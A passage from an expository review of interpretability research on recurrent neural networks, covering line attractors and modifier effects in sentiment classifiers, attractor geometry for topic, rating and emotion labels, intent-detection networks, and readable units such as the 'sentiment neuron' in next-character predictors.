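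The researchers repeated the main analyses on an LSTM, another gated architecture, and found the same arrangement of negators and intensifiers. The plain recurrent network had no clear modifier subspace and barely changed its response to "awesome" after "not". They suspect that it was too hard to train, since a plain network could in principle use the same mechanism.

### The start and end of a review

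The position of a word in the review also mattered. Training had set this GRU's initial hidden state far from the line attractor, and that state's barcode was similar to that of "extremely". The network therefore responds to the opening words as if an intensifier came before them, and the emphasis fades as the state approaches the line.

Words near the end also count for more, but through a different mechanism. A positive or negative word initially moves the output further than its lasting effect, and the excess fades over about 50 tokens. In a long review, the excess from words in the middle has faded by the time the network gives its label, but some remains from the last words. The researchers traced this to two modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens.

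Both effects are real but small. Removing the start-up emphasis lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Adding 50 padding tokens to the end of each review, to remove the extra emphasis on the last words too, lowered it by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. Twenty reviews alone would be weak evidence, but the same change lowered training accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 1,000 reviews.

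### Putting the mechanism into a bag-of-words model

If modifiers and position account for the GRU's advantage, adding them to a bag-of-words model should make it about as accurate as the GRU. To check how simple the additions could be, the researchers first approximated the change in the input Jacobian by a sum of fixed matrices, each multiplied by how far the state had moved in one direction. One term captured 83 per cent of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96 per cent and three captured 98 per cent.

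They then built a model in which each word adds

β(word) + Σ_m α_m · e^(−s/τ_m) · β′(word)

to the score. The first term is the word's ordinary weight. The sum runs over the modifiers that came before it, s tokens earlier. Each of 400 modifier words has its own strength α_m and time constant τ_m, and training sets both. In the simpler version β′ is the same as β, so a modifier can only scale a word's weight. A combined effect of −2, for example, would turn β into −β. In the richer version β′ is a separate set of weights, so that "not" can affect "awful" and "awesome" by unrelated amounts. The start and end of the review enter as two more modifiers, the latter acting backwards on the words before it.

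Maheswaranathan and Sussillo report these test accuracies:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| + start and end, scaling only | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| + start and end, separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| + modifier words, scaling only | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| + modifier words, separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| + modifier words, start and end, separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
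| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| Plain RNN | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the GRU outperforms word counting by 2.27 points, and the full model outperforms it by 2.06. This is the basis for Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's headline claim that the full model recovers more than 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage.

Separate weights for modified words add 0.64 points over plain scaling, which suggests that "not awful" is not simply "awful" with its sign reversed. The researchers cite a similar finding in linguistics, that negation works better as an added shift than as a multiplication. The start and end effects add 0.80 points without modifiers in the model but only 0.23 with them, close to the 0.22 that the GRU lost in the two experiments on position. The effects therefore overlap, so the 2.06 points can't be divided neatly among them.

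### What 90 per cent of the gap means

The result shows that a running total with short-lived modifiers is enough to reach nearly the GRU's accuracy on Yelp. The GRU might have needed something like a grammatical analysis of each sentence, but evidently it would have gained little from one. Together with the ablation, the result makes a good case that the researchers found the main mechanism.

However, the percentage is an unreliable measure of how complete the explanation of the network is. Measured against the LSTM instead of the GRU, the same model recovers 139 per cent of the gap on the same Yelp reviews, and a measure of completeness cannot exceed 100 per cent.

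The IMDB column is worse. The GRU beats word counting by only 0.16 points and the extended model beats word counting by 1.28, so the recovered share is 800 per cent. The update gate network scores slightly below word counting, so there is no gap to recover. The LSTM is the only network with a substantial lead on IMDB, and the extended model recovers only 60 per cent of it. Wang and Manning's word-pair classifier also did better on IMDB than the extended model.

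The gap also depends on how well the networks were trained. On IMDB, the 2020 LSTM scored nearly five points higher than the 2019 study's LSTM, which had done worse than word counting.

A deeper problem is that different mechanisms can reach the same accuracy. In *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) averaged learned vectors for the words in a text and applied a linear classifier. This classified 93.8 per cent of the two-label Yelp reviews correctly, and 95.7 per cent when they added vectors for pairs of adjacent words. Their model has no hidden state that moves off a line and drifts back, yet judged on accuracy alone, it would explain the GRU as well as the extended bag-of-words model does. The evidence favouring decaying modifiers comes from inside the network, above all from the ablation.

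Joulin and colleagues doubted that simple tasks like sentiment analysis were suitable for judging deep networks, which can in theory represent much more than simpler models. Their doubt also applies to interpretability. If counting word pairs works this well on a task, a researcher will have trouble telling from a network's accuracy whether the network does anything more sophisticated.

Comparing the two models review by review would be a stricter test. The GRU mislabels 4.16 per cent of the Yelp reviews and the extended model 4.37 per cent. With these error rates, the models could disagree on anywhere from about 0.2 per cent of the test set, if they mislabel nearly the same reviews, to 8.5 per cent, if they mislabel entirely different ones.

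Even close agreement on ordinary reviews might not carry over to unusual ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets, then replaced part of each model's attention computation with a simplified version. With that part reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

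Double negation would be a good test of this kind for sentiment. In the extended bag-of-words model, the effects of modifiers add up, so a second "not" pushes the score further in the same direction instead of cancelling the first. If the GRU treats "I'm not saying it's not good" as mildly positive, it does something the bag-of-words model leaves out. The toy language could not have revealed this because its rules kept one "not" from falling within the reach of another.

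A word-level convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters to each short stretch of text, makes about 30 per cent fewer errors than the GRU on two-label Yelp reviews. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) reports an error rate of 2.90 per cent for this network. The reviews therefore contain information that helps classify them but that the GRU did not use, and even a perfect explanation of the GRU would not show how a network could use it.

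Sentiment classification also requires only a limited form of negation. The network has to weaken or reverse the effect of nearby words of praise and blame, but it can ignore what the sentence denies. In "The waiter did not bring the good wine", the label doesn't depend on whether the wine was good. Recent work on negation, including *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) and *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), has moved to transformers trained on next-token prediction. The GPT-2 study treats negation as a matter of factual reliability, since missing a single "not" can turn a true statement into a false one.

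## Classification with more than two labels

Both sentiment studies used two labels and found a line attractor. Either recurrent networks generally summarise text along a line, or they did so here because there were only two labels. In 2020 Aitken and colleagues, including Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, tested this by changing the labels. They kept the fixed-point method and the gated architectures, and trained networks on three kinds of label set: topics, of which each text has exactly one; star ratings, which have an order; and emotions, several of which can apply to the same text.

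The networks always added up evidence as they read and stored the totals on an attractor manifold, a surface or solid of approximately stable fixed points. The manifold's shape and number of dimensions depended on the labels. This is probably the most direct evidence that the choice of task affects what a researcher finds inside a recurrent network.

### Exclusive topics

The topic datasets were AG News, which sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and DBPedia, which sorts encyclopaedia entries by the kind of thing they describe. When Aitken and colleagues trained a network on three of the AG News topics, it used only two dimensions, rather than the three needed to keep a separate total for each topic.

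The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of (3, 1, 0) and (13, 11, 10) both give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. N scores have N − 1 independent differences, so a network never needs to store more than N − 1 quantities to choose among N exclusive labels.

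A toy language shows what shape to expect. It has one evidence word for each topic and one neutral word, and the correct label is the topic whose evidence word appears most often. With three topics, a sports word adds (1, 0, 0) to the scores. Subtracting the average, which doesn't change the softmax output, leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The vectors for the other two topics have the same length, and any two of the three meet at an angle of 120 degrees, so all three lie in one plane and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

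Four topics give a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Shapes in this family are called simplices. The simplex for two labels is a line segment, so the line attractor from the sentiment studies is the smallest case. The network trained on three news topics had the expected triangle. As it read a sports article, its state moved from near the middle of the triangle to the sports corner, and the readout vector for sports pointed to the same corner.

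The pattern held in toy languages with up to ten labels. Aitken and colleagues measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. That threshold works well at this size because a regular simplex with ten labels has nine directions with equal variance, and any eight of them explain only 89 per cent. Beyond about twenty labels, the threshold would start to miss dimensions even in a regular simplex.

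Topic classification is even less likely than sentiment classification to reveal a network's use of word order. In the comparison by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, an LSTM labelled 86.1 per cent of AG News articles correctly and a bag-of-words model 88.8 per cent. Counting topical words can account for nearly all of a network's accuracy on this task, but only because the network would gain little accuracy by learning anything else.

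### Star ratings

A review with one to five stars also has exactly one label, so the softmax argument allows up to four dimensions. The networks trained on Yelp and Amazon star ratings mainly used two, and their fixed points formed a plane. In a conference presentation, Aitken and colleagues contrasted this with classifying text into five unrelated topics, which takes four dimensions. Both tasks have the same output format, so the difference has to come from how the labels relate to the text.

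A word that suggests five stars usually suggests four stars as well, so the network does not need a separate total for each rating. But this makes it puzzling that one dimension is not enough, as it was for positive and negative labels. The following invented word counts show why a second one helps. They give the number of times each word appears in a thousand reviews with each rating:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Sentiment | Intensity |
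|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 20 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 4 | −4 | +1 |
| amazing | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 20 | +4 | +1 |
| okay | 4 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| table | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns summarise the other five. In every row, the other five values equal 10, plus the sentiment value times (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), plus the intensity value times (2, −1, −2, −1, 2). A network that adds up each of these two values separately over a review can therefore recover the relative evidence for all five ratings.

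Total sentiment alone doesn't distinguish a review with one "awful" and one "amazing" from a review with two "okay"s, because both total 0. But the first review's word counts add up to (24, 18, 16, 18, 24), which favours the two extreme ratings, while the second's add up to (8, 26, 32, 26, 8), which favours three stars. The intensity total separates the two reviews, since it is +2 for the first and −6 for the second.

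Aitken and colleagues interpreted the two dimensions of the networks trained on real reviews roughly as sentiment and intensity. They also tried a toy language whose words differed only in sentiment, but it did not match these networks. In that language, one running total determines the rating, so a network does not need to track intensity. A toy language whose words varied in both sentiment and intensity matched better.

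The Yelp results are especially useful because networks trained on positive and negative labels for Yelp reviews had a line attractor rather than a plane. The text conveyed intensity in both cases, but a researcher who studied only the two-label networks would have had little chance of finding it.

### Predicting the shape from word counts

Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes without examining a network. They counted how often each word occurs under each label in a whole training set, put the counts in a table like the one above, and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds a small set of patterns across the labels that can be combined to rebuild every row, and ranks them by how much of the table each one accounts for. Researchers in information retrieval had long used it to compare documents, under the name latent semantic analysis.

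After each word's average is subtracted, decomposing the invented table returns exactly the two patterns used above. The sentiment pattern accounts for 68 per cent of the remaining variation and the intensity pattern for the other 32. If the labels are instead unrelated topics, each with its own vocabulary, N topics need N − 1 patterns of similar importance. The number of important patterns predicts the dimension of the attractor manifold, and the position of each label among those patterns predicts its shape.

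This is a stronger result than finding a plane and then giving its axes plausible names, because the prediction could have failed. It also shows that the main geometry has little to do with word order, since shuffling the words in every text would not change a table of counts. The short-lived effects of "not" and "extremely" that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found would not show up in such a table, so a researcher who used the counts to decide which dimensions of a network to study would miss them.

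Later researchers made similar predictions for models trained to predict the next token. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) starts from a table of which words follow which contexts, where a context is the text so far. Contexts that can be followed by the same set of words should end up with similar internal vectors, even if the frequencies of those words differ. Here too, one can calculate the geometry from the training data before training the model.

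*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) assumes that training can adjust the vector for every context freely, but a recurrent network can't do this because it computes every vector with the same update. The theory's predictions can suggest where the network's hidden states should lie, but they don't explain how it gets from one state to the next.

### Emotions that can occur together

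When labels are not mutually exclusive, the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each one, turning its score y into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Adding a constant to all the scores now changes the probabilities. With two emotions, for example, scores of (0, 0) give each a probability of 50 per cent, and scores of (10, 10) make both almost certain. The network therefore needs to store all N quantities for N independent labels.

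The expected shape also changes. Two labels have four possible outcomes (neither, only the first, only the second, or both), which form the corners of a square. Three labels give the eight corners of a cube, and more labels give a hypercube, a higher-dimensional cube. Aitken and colleagues found these shapes with toy languages, and found a roughly square one in networks trained on two emotions from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions.

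Most comments in GoEmotions have only one emotion, so a network trained on them gets few examples of the "both" corner and could almost treat the labels as exclusive. The researchers therefore rebalanced the data before training. Even so, networks trained on three emotions stayed close to two dimensions instead of filling a cube. Three exclusive labels would also need two dimensions, so the emotions may still not have overlapped enough, though other correlations between them could have the same effect. The GoEmotions result is therefore weaker evidence than the results for topics and star ratings, but it fits the view that the statistics of the labels matter more than the format of the output.

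### Dimensions and the training penalty

The number of dimensions depends on how the network is trained as well as on the task. Training often includes L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights to keep the network from fitting accidents of the training data. Aitken and colleagues found that a strong penalty could collapse the manifold to fewer dimensions, and that a weak one could leave it with more. This makes sense if some dimensions improve the predictions only slightly, because keeping them then reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty. A researcher who finds a line where the word counts predict a plane may therefore be seeing an effect of the penalty rather than a new fact about the task.

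N − 1 quantities are enough to represent any combination of relative scores for N labels, but a network can often choose the right label with fewer. For example, seven readout vectors could point in evenly spaced directions in a plane. For a state far along one of these directions, the corresponding label scores highest, so two dimensions are enough for seven labels.

Such a network handles mixed evidence poorly. Equal evidence for the first and third labels adds up to a state along the second spoke, so the network predicts the second label even though the text contains no evidence for it. This can't happen in a simplex, because a mixture of two labels lies between their corners and is closer to them than to any other corner. Whether a network needs the full N − 1 dimensions may therefore depend on how often its texts contain evidence for several labels.

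### Sorting requests by intent

Requests to voice assistants are a good test of classification with more than two labels, because each is short and usually has one intent. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) used SNIPS, a set of 14,484 requests with seven intents, such as playing music, getting the weather and rating a book. They chose it because the intents are almost equally common, at 14.1 to 14.5 per cent each. Their networks were small, mostly with 10 to 20 units, and included plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

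The intent networks partly resemble the topic networks. Each request moves the hidden state outwards from its starting point, and the final states form seven clusters, one for each intent, at roughly equal distances from the start. The readout vector for each intent points almost exactly at that intent's cluster, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, where 1 would mean the same direction.

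With seven labels, the simplex should have had six dimensions, but many networks had only four or five at the usual threshold of 95 per cent of the variance. The number varied with the architecture, the size of the hidden state and the size of the word vectors, and networks with fewer dimensions were no less accurate. The threshold is unlikely to explain the difference, because four directions would cover only about 67 per cent of the variance in a regular simplex with seven equally common labels. Also, at most five clusters can be equally far from one another in four dimensions. So these networks did not form a simplex, and their arrangement is perhaps closer to the spokes of a wheel.

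The fixed points also differed. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found a few isolated stable points, rather than a continuous surface, and a number of saddle points, which attract the state from most directions but push it away along at least one. A GRU with 16 units had three stable points and four saddles, and a plain network with 10 units had five stable points and sixteen saddles. None of the networks they list had as many stable points as intents, so the state can't settle at a different stable point for each intent.

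The networks could still be adding up evidence. One example request, "What is the weather forecast for Garrison", has seven words. A state that drifts slowly towards a distant stable point could hold a running total for seven words but would lose it over the 175 words of an average Yelp review. If so, text length also affects which mechanism a researcher finds, and long reviews are better for studying stable memory. Training the same networks on longer requests would be a fairly simple way to test this.

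In January 2026, the same researchers published an extended study, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, with a second, much less balanced dataset. This dataset, ATIS, has 5,871 requests for flight information and 26 intents, but almost 74 per cent of the requests have the intent "flight". Only 22 intents occur in the training set, and 16 of those also occur in the test set. The study analysed these 16 in a GRU with 64 units.

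The GRU labelled 93.7 per cent of the requests correctly, but answering "flight" every time would get about 71 per cent. Nine dimensions covered 95 per cent of the variance, whereas a simplex would have 15 dimensions for 16 labels, or 21 for all the intents in training. But on data this unbalanced, the 95 per cent threshold can miss rare intents. Only 6 of the 888 test requests are labelled "meal", so a dimension used only for "meal" would add very little variance even if the network relied on it.

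The individual intents show more clearly what went wrong. The study measured how well each intent's final states separated from the others (from −1 to 1, with higher values for a clearer cluster) and how closely its readout vector pointed at the centre of its cluster. It compared both with the F1 score, which is 1 if the network finds every request with an intent and never assigns that intent wrongly:

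| Intent | Training requests | Test requests | F1 score | Separation | Readout alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

"Flight" is close to the ideal, with a clear cluster and a readout vector that points to it. The states for "meal" are mixed with those of other rare intents, and the network never labels a "meal" request correctly. The "flight number" requests form about as clear a cluster as those for "flight", but the readout vector points in a rather different direction, and the network labels only a quarter of them correctly. The recurrent part seems to have learned a distinction that the output mostly fails to use. "Aircraft" is roughly the reverse, since its cluster overlaps with others but the readout is accurate,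 and the network still labels two-thirds of its requests correctly.

With eight or nine test requests per intent, one or two different answers would change these scores a lot, so the individual cases are suggestive at best. The overall pattern is more convincing. The intents with many examples have well-separated clusters, and most of the rare ones don't. *Bias in Intent Detection* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2025), from the same group, proposed using measurements of this kind to detect bias.

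The number of labels in a target task is also a poor guide to how much a network has learned, unless each label is common enough to affect training. The ATIS network can output 22 intents, but its training set has only six examples of "meal", so learning what distinguishes "meal" from the other intents would barely reduce its training loss.

### Beyond adding up evidence

All these tasks reward a network for adding up evidence about a whole text. Aitken and colleagues say that language modelling and translation can't be solved by pure integration. Adding up the words read so far gives the same total for "the dog chased the" and "chased the the dog", even though useful predictions of the next word would differ. The evidence relevant to next-word prediction also keeps changing. Evidence that a noun is coming becomes useless once the noun has arrived, whereas evidence that a review is positive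 stays relevant to the end.

*Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that turn one sequence into another, as in translation. These networks also use attention, so they are not strictly recurrent language models. The researchers split each hidden state into a part that depends only on the position in the sequence and a part that depends only on the input. Which part influenced attention more depended on what the task required, in both recurrent and non-recurrent designs.

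## Sentiment and text format in next-character prediction

Researchers have explained next-character prediction networks one property at a time. They trained a network on ordinary text, then looked for a unit whose value tracked a property a person could name, such as whether the text was inside quotation marks.

### Units that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, wanted to know whether LSTMs use long-range memory on real text. They chose two texts with very different structures. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* has 3.3 million characters of almost entirely plain English, while the Linux kernel's source code has 6.2 million characters and is full of brackets, comments and indentation.

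They ran a trained LSTM over a passage and coloured each character according to the memory value of a single unit, from red at −1 to blue at +1. If text inside quotation marks is one colour and the rest is the other, the unit probably tracks quotations.

One unit's value was high at the start of each line and fell a little with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotations, inside comments or in the brackets after an "if", and another's value rose with indentation depth. During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, but the quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230. The researchers suggest that it developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

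These units make sense given the task. The *War and Peace* file has a line break roughly every 70 characters, and the best clue to where the next break will come is the distance from the previous one. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that predicts from the frequencies of short strings, using only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was much better at predicting line breaks and closing brackets. For closing braces in the kernel code, it was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage increased as the distance grew to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

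They don't report how many units lack a readable role, so their examples don't show how typical the readable ones are. They also don't remove the readable units to see which predictions get worse.

Their analysis of errors suggests that the readable units cover a small part of the task. Line breaks make up only about 1.4 per cent of the characters in *War and Peace*. The best LSTM gave the correct character a probability below one half 42 per cent of the time. At least 37 per cent of these errors came right after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, mostly where the network had to start a new word. A much smaller LSTM made about 44,000 more errors. About 81 per cent of the difference came from characters that a model using at most the last nine characters could predict. The larger network therefore gained mostly in short-range prediction, which none of the readable units explains.

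### Patterns across many units

Later tools looked for groups of units instead. In LSTMVis, by Strobelt and colleagues, the user marks a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, then searches the rest of the text for passages where many of the same units exceed it.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Marking the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, although these began with different words. The network seems to distinguish noun phrases by a pattern across units. In text, they rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. A network trained to predict the next chord of pop songs had more such units, including some that stayed on from the start of a standard chord progression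 until it resolved. Single readable units may therefore be more common where the data have a regular, repeating structure.

LSTMVis can help users form a hypothesis but can't confirm it. The researchers checked the hypothesis about phrases separately, by computing the pattern of active units for every labelled phrase in a sample and applying principal component analysis to the patterns. Noun phrases and verb phrases separated, which shows that the hidden state contains information that distinguishes them. This result doesn't show whether the network uses that information to choose the next word.

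*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured how much each word changes each unit on average, then grouped words and units by these effects. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, "he" and "she" affected the units similarly, while "for" affected them quite differently. Each word generally changed almost every unit, and each unit could respond strongly to a set of words. Searching such a network for one unit per property will miss most of what it stores.

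### The sentiment unit

The best-known readable unit comes from a much larger network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a single-layer network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (one character, in plain English text) of Amazon product reviews. They used the multiplicative LSTM, a variant that learned faster than the ordinary LSTM in their tests. One pass through the 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes, took about a month on four graphics processors.

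The researchers set out to learn whether next-character prediction could produce a good representation of sentiment. They chose review data because earlier networks trained on novels had done poorly at classifying reviews. They were surprised by how compact the representation was.

To test it, they ran the trained network on labelled reviews and passed its final memory values for each review to a linear classifier. They trained only this classifier on the labels, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The classifier used very few units, and one mattered far more than the rest. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

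A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the IMDB test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. The single unit outperformed every network trained on IMDB labels in the 2019 and 2020 sentiment studies, but its network had learned from tens of millions of reviews rather than tens of thousands.

A character-by-character plot shows the unit's value shifting sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post about the same work, notes that the value also shifts at the ends of phrases. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, though "in the film" expresses no opinion. The unit therefore responds to more than single words, but neither publication explains how the network computes these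 shifts.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affects the output. A next-character predictor can write text by choosing a character according to its own probabilities, reading that character as input and repeating. The researchers fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote. With +1 it produced mostly praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and with −1 it produced complaints. Some complaints included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The researchers published samples but didn't measure how often the writing had the intended sentiment. This is still better evidence than the coloured text of 2015, because it shows that changing the unit changes what the network writes.

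### Why sentiment helps to predict characters

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network represents sentiment so cleanly. They think sentiment probably helps prediction a lot, because it is such an important part of a review.

As an invented example, suppose a review has reached "I would " and the next letter is "n", for "not recommend", in 40 per cent of negative reviews and 5 per cent of positive ones. If half of all reviews are negative, a network with no record of sentiment can at best give "n" a probability of 22.5 per cent every time. A network that has recorded the sentiment can give it 40 per cent in negative reviews and 5 per cent in positive ones. The loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct character, and the record reduces the average loss at this character by about 0.14 bits.

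This gain is small, but it recurs with one opinion word after another because a review usually keeps the same general attitude throughout. In a novel, the tone of one sentence probably helps less to predict the wording of a sentence two pages later. Radford and colleagues write that a network trained on books can't be expected to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

The example also allows a rough estimate of how much sentiment helps prediction overall. The average review in the Amazon data has about 460 bytes, and the network's loss was 1.12 bits per byte, or about 520 bits per review. If a review had twenty places like the one after "I would ", tracking its sentiment would reduce that loss by at most 2.8 bits, or roughly half a per cent. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller. But training can evidently produce a very clear sentiment unit even if sentiment helps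 prediction only a little. In that case, a complete explanation of the unit would leave nearly all of the network's predictions unexplained.

None of this explains why sentiment is concentrated in one unit rather than spread over hundreds. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's gates may encourage this, because they scale each unit separately.

### Limits on other texts

The network's advantage was largest on short texts that resembled its training data. Using all its units, it set a record of 91.8 per cent accuracy on the single-sentence film reviews of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On two-label Yelp reviews it reached 95.22 per cent, slightly less than the GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on Yelp labels. Using 10,000 times as many labelled Yelp reviews raised its accuracy by only a little over one percentage point.

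Radford and colleagues offer two explanations related to the training task. Amazon product reviews don't discuss hospitality or atmosphere, which matter in restaurant reviews, so training on them didn't require the network to learn about either. And on long documents, the network probably focuses on the last few sentences. It also did poorly at judging whether two image captions have similar meanings, a task with sentences such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

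### Classifying without the sentiment unit

Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest of the Toronto company Kira Systems questioned how much depends on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, an undated paper whose latest references are from 2018, used the published weights of the same network. They trained classifiers on all its units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

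| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford sentences it raised accuracy slightly. The researchers also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers did better on the Stanford sentences than the sentiment unit alone.

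The comparison with random sets is uneven, because each of those classifiers could combine a hundred numbers and the sentiment unit supplies only one. No other result in the paper suggests that a typical single unit is nearly as informative as the sentiment unit. But Donnelly and Roegiest's ablation does show that the other 4,095 units together contain most of the same sentiment information. Radford and colleagues had concluded that one unit represents almost all the sentiment information in the network, because adding the others improved their IMDB scores only slightly. That small gain shows only that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit already provides.

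The ablation is weaker evidence about the unit's role in next-character prediction. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs after the network had finished reading, so the unit was still active during reading and could influence the other units. Testing that role would mean holding the unit at a constant value while the network reads and measuring how much the loss per character rises. Neither paper reports this test. The unit could be unnecessary for a classifier but important for predicting characters, or the reverse.

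In a second experiment that bears on memory, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence. Accuracy with all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to guessing. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30 per cent. When they averaged each unit's value over the whole text instead of using its final value, the added words reduced accuracy much less.

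This is a weakness in a classifier but may be sensible in a predictor, because the next few characters probably depend more on the sentiment of the current sentence than on that of the whole review. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of local sentiment. The networks trained on labels instead kept a lasting total along their line attractor. Next-character networks and classifiers may therefore represent different quantities, even if both can label a review.

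### What a readable unit leaves unexplained

If a unit's value tracks a property such as sentiment or grammatical number, training on prediction alone has produced a record of that property. Overwriting the value can show that the record affects the output. For the line attractor, researchers could also explain how a word moves the state and why the change lasts. They haven't explained how the network gets from the letters of "not bad" to a higher value in the sentiment unit, or how that value changes the probability of each possible next character.

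Searching for readable units also favours properties the researcher can already name. A person reading coloured text will notice a unit that tracks quotations, but may dismiss one that combines spelling, word position and topic in a way that helps prediction. Units of the second kind could easily be more typical in a network with 4,096 units.

### Sentiment as a continuation prompt

Sentiment probably affects few predictions in ordinary text, but a researcher can write a text whose next word depends almost entirely on it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, used prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and compared the model's scores for positive words such as "great" and negative words such as "terrible". They wanted the simplest task that would reveal sentiment in small models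 through next-token prediction, without further training.

Their models were transformers, including GPT-2 and Pythia. The researchers looked for a direction that separated the internal vectors at positive adjectives from those at negative ones. Several methods gave similar directions. In one Pythia model, they replaced only the part of the vector along one of these directions with the corresponding part from a review of the opposite sentiment. With the best direction, this reversed the prediction for all the artificial reviews and for 53.5 per cent of pairs of real phrases from the Stanford data, compared with 0.6 per cent of those pairs for a random direction.

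They also removed the direction from every layer and position while a larger Pythia model classified Stanford sentences. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It started at 100 because they had kept only sentences the model classified correctly. They ablated the running model itself, so the experiment tests what the model uses to make its own prediction, unlike removing the sentiment unit from a separate classifier. The model's answer to the prompt clearly depends on sentiment along this direction, but the result is only weak evidence about its predictions in other texts.

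Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on this prompt to 82 per cent, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding phrase at the comma and look it up later. A recurrent network can't use this method. An earlier version of the study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), found something similar in the smallest GPT-2 model. Some of its attention heads collect sentiment at the word "movie" near the end of the prompt, and others read it from there.

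Researchers found a single quantity that runs from negative to positive whether they trained on labels, searched for a unit or wrote a prompt. The agreement across such different networks is encouraging, but these studies mainly tested the contrast between positive and negative, which one number can express. Networks trained on star ratings also represented intensity. Prompting next-token predictors for a rating from one to five would be an easy way to check whether they do the same.

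## Grammar in networks trained on different tasks

Sentiment classifiers and next-character predictors seem to store different information, but the studies of them also used different architectures, texts and network sizes. To find out how much the training task matters, researchers have to train similar networks on different tasks and test each for the same ability. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups did this with grammar, which a network needs much more for some tasks than for others.

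### The agreement problem

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used such sentences to test whether LSTMs learn anything about sentence structure, in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

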